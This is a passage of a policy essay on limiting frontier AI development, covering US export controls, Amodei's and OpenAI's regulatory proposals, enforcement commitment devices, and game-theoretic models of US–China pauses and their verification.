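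The US federal government opposes slowing AI development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have followed President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But his administration accepts some role in safety. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress mention a programme that gives the government 30 days of early access to new models, which helps defenders repair software before attackers can use the same abilities.

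Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton expects them to take up the subject. To pass a law, they would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Even then, the agencies that enforce the law would report to a president who had opposed it, so a lab could reasonably consider enforcement quite unlikely until at least 2029.

### Chip export controls

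Washington has been far more willing to restrict Chinese labs. Its chip export controls are the closest any government has come to enforcing a compute ceiling on frontier developers. They limit what Nvidia and other suppliers may sell to Chinese labs, not what those labs may train, so Washington deals mostly with companies that it can fine and whose shipments it can stop.

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
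|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of links between chips | Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Rewrote the limits to cover those chips | Nvidia made the H20, with much less computing speed |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 after all, for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
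| December 2025 | Agreed to allow the H200, for 25 percent of the revenue | A chip with over six times the H20's rated speed could be sold legally |
| November 2026 | Required licences for foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

The first rule left a gap that a chip designer could use within months, and closing it took a year. In August 2023, while the gap was still open, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter controls. One would expect this kind of rush from firms that believe controls will be enforced and still have time to act.

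Smuggling created a second gap. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips matched Nvidia's H100 and ran in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven months. A violator can owe twice the value of the sale, so a smuggler who makes 40 percent on each shipment should stop once the chance of paying exceeds 20 percent. But smugglers often work through small trading companies that are judgment-proof, as economists call them, because they can close before anyone collects.

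Chinese labs also learned to use limited hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips in roughly two months. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage data traffic, which made up for much of the link speed lost to the export rule. The run needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money, so the controls did have an effect. Nobody can measure how far behind or ahead Chinese labs would be without them.

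Anyone drafting a domestic limit can learn most from the reversals of 2025. The government banned a chip, then gave way within about three months after the ban cost a large American company money. It then arranged to receive a share of the sales, which gave it a financial reason to keep licensing them. Both parties in Congress supported these controls, which targeted a foreign rival. A ceiling on American labs would have less political support, and enforcing it would cost American companies money from the first day.

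### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits on the whole industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls his an early outline of legislation. The details below come from accounts of his essay by UA.News and in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
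|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed auditors test models, and the government may block those with unacceptable risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each lab with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do |
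| A speed limit on self-improvement | A much stronger new model may not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days; an agency may extend the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | A regulator may stop labs from training or deploying models above set capability levels without matching safeguards |

In his earlier essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and called for government power to block or reverse a release. The new version extends that power to training and to use inside the lab, which a bar on release does not cover. For the fifth principle, he also considers limiting the compute that goes into capabilities, but he prefers capability levels, although these are harder for a regulator to measure.

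His speed limit is the most specific of the five. He calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and likens the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If the research speedup from AI doubles every three months, such a wait leaves a lab with 50 to 63 percent of that speedup, compared with 90 percent under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

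The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that it takes six more generations of models to get from the start of self-improvement to the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would add up to 12 to 18 months. That is a serious delay, though older models and human researchers would keep working in the meantime. A lab could also shorten the total by making fewer and larger jumps, or by arguing that a new model isn't "much stronger" than the last.

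Other critics on this side want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban avoids arguments about how fast AI development should go, but inspectors would still need a way to recognise superintelligence before a lab had built it.

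The opposite complaint is that the plan gives the government too much power, or gives it to the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan attack, claims that the auditors would come from a network of groups tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the whole country is arguing about AI.

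Le Pogam's objection is the stronger of the two. Amodei's earlier essay called for safeguards against political favouritism and would have limited the blocking power to four named risks, but an administration that disliked a company could still do it serious harm by halting its internal research. The concern about auditors is simpler to address, because a law could have the agency choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all the labs.

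Investors did not seem to think the proposals would hurt Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors may have expected Congress to do nothing, or expected a law to hurt rivals more. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside the company.

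### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's piece. They propose shared industry standards that would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and require a lab to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. This argument goes further than Amodei's in one respect, because it gives a reason to hold back a model that has passed every safety test.

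The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also complains that it makes large safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and cites its September halt, made at a "real competitive cost", as an example.

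InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity scores, which come from OpenAI's own code. At present, then, nobody could prove a breach and nobody would punish one, so both q and F are zero. Downes's short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if the statement is judged as a rule. But Altman describes it as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and labs that only want assurance about each other could make some use of a shared measure.

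### Tying the enforcer's hands

Amodei's second and fifth principles allow the government to block a model but do not require it to. An official would have to decide each time to act against one of the country's most valuable companies, whose lawyers would be ready to contest the decision. A law can instead make the stop automatic, so that an official has to act to lift it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a trigger to the rule that makes stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a preset level. The exchanges set the rule in calm times so that nobody would have to make the decision during a panic. American exchanges stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, and they did so four times in March 2020. The trigger works because everyone can see the index. A trigger based on research compute or on the date when a model finished training is much closer to being visible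 to everyone than one based on estimated risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also recognize a power to stop only after somebody has used it or tested it in front of outside observers. For AI, a regulator could hold a yearly drill in which each lab halts its largest run for an hour.

Amodei's waiting period begins automatically, which makes it more credible than his fifth principle. But it expires after 90 days unless the agency acts, and a timid or understaffed agency will let it lapse. As with any pause, it would be safer for the wait to continue by default until the agency certified the model.

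Writing the trigger early also guards against overreaction. Fist and Khan fear that public pressure after a disaster might lead a government to adopt ill-considered or draconian rules, and they give a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

A government can also bind itself by giving enforcement to an independent agency. The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government which cannot keep its promise of low inflation is better off appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker will want to keep the promise even when doing so becomes hard. An AI agency could likewise have a mandate limited to safety, fixed terms for its heads, and its own income from fees. The drawback is that Rogoff's banker responds less well to economic shocks, and an agency with such a narrow mandate might similarly keep a ceiling in place after a foreign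 rival had made it pointless.

A regulator's independence is also hard to secure. In *Seila Law* (2020) the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. The aviation regulator that Amodei took as his model has a mixed record. It delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and it grounded the aircraft in March 2019 only after most other countries had.

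Courts can help where an agency won't act. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. A lenient president cannot easily stop private plaintiffs from suing. But plaintiffs can sue only after someone is harmed, and no lab could pay the damages from a catastrophe, so both men regard liability as an addition to regulation. Congress can also keep a veto. The AI Overwatch bill, one of three export measures that Amodei supports, would let Congress block chip sales to China that the administration wanted to license.

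The last device is to require a deposit in advance. American law already requires coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine, and they get the money back after restoring the land. A lab could deposit money with a trustee and forfeit it if an agreed auditor confirmed a breach. To deter a breach worth $41 billion with a 90 percent chance of forfeiture, the deposit would have to be about $46 billion. Anthropic had roughly $210 billion available after its listing, so it could pay, but most smaller labs could not. If the deposit earned 5 percent a year and the company could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the bond would cost it $2.3 billion a year.

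The risk of error adds to the cost. In the earlier audit example, with a second inspection after each alarm, each honest lab would be wrongly found in violation about once in fifty years. With $46 billion at stake, that is an expected loss of almost $0.9 billion a year, and labs would insist on an appeal before the trustee paid out. The terms of the bond should also name who receives the money. If it goes to the treasury, a friendly government can return it to the lab. Labs that kept the limit would go to court to collect all of it if they were the recipients, but they would also have a reason to accuse their rivals.

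## Limits on labs in different countries

A government can stop labs on its own territory but not those in a rival state. The usual objection to a national limit is therefore that it gives the lead to a foreign competitor, nearly always China. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial advantage in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient.

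The objection that safety rules would make America lose the AI race with China applies only weakly to testing and reporting duties. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A pause or a tight compute ceiling would have a much larger effect.

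### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his scenario of an 18-month climb. This follower starts six months behind the leader and advances in two ways: it does its own research, and it picks up methods that the leader has developed. If its own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of the gap G, the follower catches a halted leader after

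ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, provided that *a* and δ stay constant. At the start, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work. Once the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly with its own slow research. It needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

This is the best reply to the objection, because it means that a domestic slowdown also slows the followers. But nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan calculates it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, so the catch-up time is an assumption of his model. In his simpler version with constant speeds, the share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest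 Chinese company would catch up in around six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Gan's model gives the same figure for a follower that learns nothing from the leader.

The leading country can also slow down only so far, because its labs must keep at least about 0.85 percent of their compute in capability research to stay ahead. If there were no foreign rival, 0.06 percent would be best for three domestic labs. With a rival, that share lets the follower overtake the leader after 13.6 months.

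Some national limits even raise the risk for the whole world if the follower keeps racing. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the first country to reach AI that outclasses human scientists ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other's programme. In the last column, the second country continues until it also reaches AI at that level.

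| Limit on the leader's labs | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| A 12-month pause with safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Fixed shares: 5 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |
| A monthly ceiling on risk | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Only older models may help with research | 87 percent | 97 percent |

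The risk ceiling and the rule about older models do badly because they slow the leader late in development. The follower can then catch up when both countries have very capable models, and the world faces two dangerous programmes instead of one. Fixed shares spread the delay more evenly. The large benefits in the middle column depend on the winner being able and willing to stop its rival's programme safely, and Gan has no evidence that it could. The objection is therefore partly right, since a unilateral limit can gain some time but a poorly chosen one makes things worse.

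### A mutual pause and its response window

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. For the first year this hardly matters, since a mutual pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe and a unilateral one leaves 29. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken, whereas a mutual pause can continue. After 24 months the chance falls to 7 percent, and after 36 months to 2.3. (If both countries later finish the climb, the 24-month pause still leaves 79 percent, because the follower's safety research is slower.)

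Each country still has to worry that the other will advance in secret. In 1989 a US government paper on verifying the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan focuses on the third task. The leader's response window is the time a cheating follower needs to reach the level at which the leader paused, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

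While everyone complies with a pause, the visible gap in capability stays the same, but compute keeps growing, so the time a follower needs to catch up by cheating shrinks. A follower needs 12 months if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

#### The price of deterrence

To find out when the window becomes too short, Gan assigns values to the outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

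- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- advance while the other waits: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- wait while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A cheat that the other country discovers in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret advance at a rate of *m* a month, and the window is *w* months. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) · (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

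which means that *mw* has to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so *m* can be at most 0.056. The two conditions meet at a window of 0.383/0.056, or about 6.89 months. Below that, deterring a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth.

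| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so both prefer the agreement until month 18.9. They may still race before then, because racing is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to race.

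Monitoring can deter a country from secretly advancing without being able to catch it reliably. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters would catch a secret advance in time in only 32 percent of cases. If the countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed about half the time. A government that wanted to keep that chance below 10 percent would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. The agreement therefore works only if each side has correctly judged how tempted the other is to cheat.

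#### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both prefer the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
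| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's compute, is six months behind and copies nothing | Never |

Matched safety research helps in two ways. In Gan's simulation it cuts the risk left by a 36-month pause by about a third, and he applies the same cut to the 10 percent in the example. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will also pay more for monitoring. Together these lower the necessary window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries buy twice as much of it, which lowers the window to 3.45 months. (Month 31.8 is where the example ends, because the 36-month pause would then expire before a cheat could catch up.)

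Rivals that are more alike have less time to detect cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months through its own research, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and the other has only until that lead becomes decisive to detect it. Cheaper monitoring makes some of these agreements possible again. At half the cost, 4.4 months is enough time to start one.

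I would not put much weight on the 18.9 months. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. In his main example, the follower's own research is also very weak, equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. With the tenfold compute advantage given by Astral Codex Ten, China would have 10 percent of the leader's compute. Under the square-root returns that Gan assumes, its own research would then run at 32 percent of the leader's pace instead of 13. Gan's results on either side of that, for 27 and 42 percent, put the last month at 8.0 and 2.5. China may use its chips less productively, but the date could easily be much earlier than his main example implies.

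The example's risks are also milder than those of the scenario it comes from. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in that scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. If the leader's own full-speed climb carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

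Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in his calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the end of the climb first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, such as for a military or cyber operation.

### Four designs for an agreement

Gan set out to test the agreement in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, and assumes the government follows his group's advice.

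Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that would act much earlier and stop much more, led by an executive council of the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which labs may continue unless auditors find the risks unacceptable. In a fourth design, a coalition uses its control of the chip supply to hold back countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues include such controls in their agreement, and Choussat and Khoja would use them against a country that refused inspection.

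| Design | Cap | Verification | Response to a breach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No frontier development beyond the level of top human experts | Declared compute, counted chips, audited data centres, open research | The other side resumes, in Gan's test | 2035 to 2040 |
| Scher and colleagues | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²²; a ban on research toward superintelligence | Monitored chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Sanctions, visa bans, export controls, and disruption of the project if necessary | Until it is safe to continue, perhaps decades |
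| Conditional treaty | None in advance; strict oversight above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and management | A network of national AI safety institutes may pause development | While the risks are unacceptable |
| Chip coalition | The chips that outsiders can obtain | Suppliers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Cutting off supplies, or sabotage | As long as the coalition controls the supply |

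The proposed international compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that difference equals more than eight years of efficiency gains. The lowest threshold comes from a draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the number.

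The limit of 10²⁴ operations would prohibit new training runs a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek's R1 model or larger, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous. They would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside a monitored facility. At the speeds used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Better algorithms would soon shorten that time, so they would also restrict research into such algorithms, which is far harder to police than chips.

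The conditional treaty requires the least of labs and the most of auditors. Its weakness is that tests can reveal a danger but cannot establish that a model is safe, as Britain's AI Security Institute has said of its own evaluations. The treaty's effect therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil want, the treaty could amount to a ban, but if national institutes must show that it is dangerous, they may act too late. The institutes would also have to agree on what is unacceptable, and a government that distrusts foreign regulators is unlikely to let them stop its leading lab.

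Plan A's five years look far too long under Gan's formula. For two equal rivals that regard a 12-month lead as decisive, it leaves a window of about 16 days after 60 months. But the formula lets a cheat use all of its normal research compute, which Plan A and Scher and colleagues' agreement would both prevent by inspecting chips. By month 20 of a pause, for example, the follower owns ten times as many chips as it did at the start. If inspectors can confine a secret programme to a tenth of them, the cheat has no more compute than it would have had on the first day, so it still needs 12 months to catch up. If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the hidden stock cannot grow and the window stops shrinking. A long pause is therefore much more plausible if the agreement covers new chips from its first day.

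### Countries that refuse to join

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, doesn't bind other countries. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They expect most states to join a coalition led by the two countries in order to gain security and access to permitted AI, and they propose sanctions on states that don't join.

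In Gan's calibration, chip controls only modestly slow a country that stays outside an agreement. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving what it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at the leading labs would therefore slow the follower more than tighter chip controls would, though this result depends on the assumption that the follower mostly copies. Chips matter more for a country that does most of its own research. US chip controls have also been easy to evade.

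Choussat and Khoja go further, suggesting that a country that refused inspections or later revoked them could face sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks that quietly spoil its training runs. Such threats might persuade a reluctant state to negotiate. They could also provoke the conflict that an agreement is meant to prevent, and a nuclear power would probably retaliate.

People disagree about whether a country should limit its own labs before it reaches an international deal. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in Plan A before the deal with China. He now thinks that the United States is more likely to get a deal if it has already introduced a good version of the rules domestically, and that voters want such rules whatever China does. His political argument seems right, but a leader that slows down first uses up part of its lead. Under the fixed shares in the earlier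 table, the follower's catch-up time falls to 4.5 months at its lowest, which is less than Gan's example requires for an agreement. A domestic limit would therefore work better as an opening offer with an early review date than as a policy kept for years while negotiations continue.

### What inspectors learn

Inspection that shows whether a country is complying can also expose its secrets. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals so seldom limit their weapons because enough transparency to reassure one side can threaten the security of the other. Gan cites them but leaves this problem out of his game, where monitoring only uses up resources.

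By his numbers, the agreement cannot begin if the cost of monitoring is more than 74 percent above his baseline. If the secrets a country exposed were worth as much to it as the inspections cost, the total cost would double and there would be no agreement.

Choussat and Khoja argue that labs leak their secrets anyway, and note that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. Counting a warhead doesn't teach an inspector how to build one, but reading a lab's code and work logs reveals its methods. Leaks on that scale would also make the rivals more alike, which shortens the response window. It is safer to start with what inspectors can count, such as chips and power, and open the code only when the counts leave a serious doubt.

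### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are a long way from any of these designs. At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange about risks and benefits. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing calls it the China–US AI Dialogue and, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording.

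Before the November round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Xi and Trump then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

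A day later Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase is vague. None of these announcements sets a limit on compute, capability or speed.

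Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into systems in the other country. A government could use a working channel to explain that such a break-in was an accident and not an attack, but not to prove that its labs had stopped training.

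Expectations for anything larger are low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than September's modest results, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Institute for Progress proposes using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin that work without accepting a limit, and they would need its results before they could rely on one.

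Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about American restrictions on the chips that any serious agreement would have to count.
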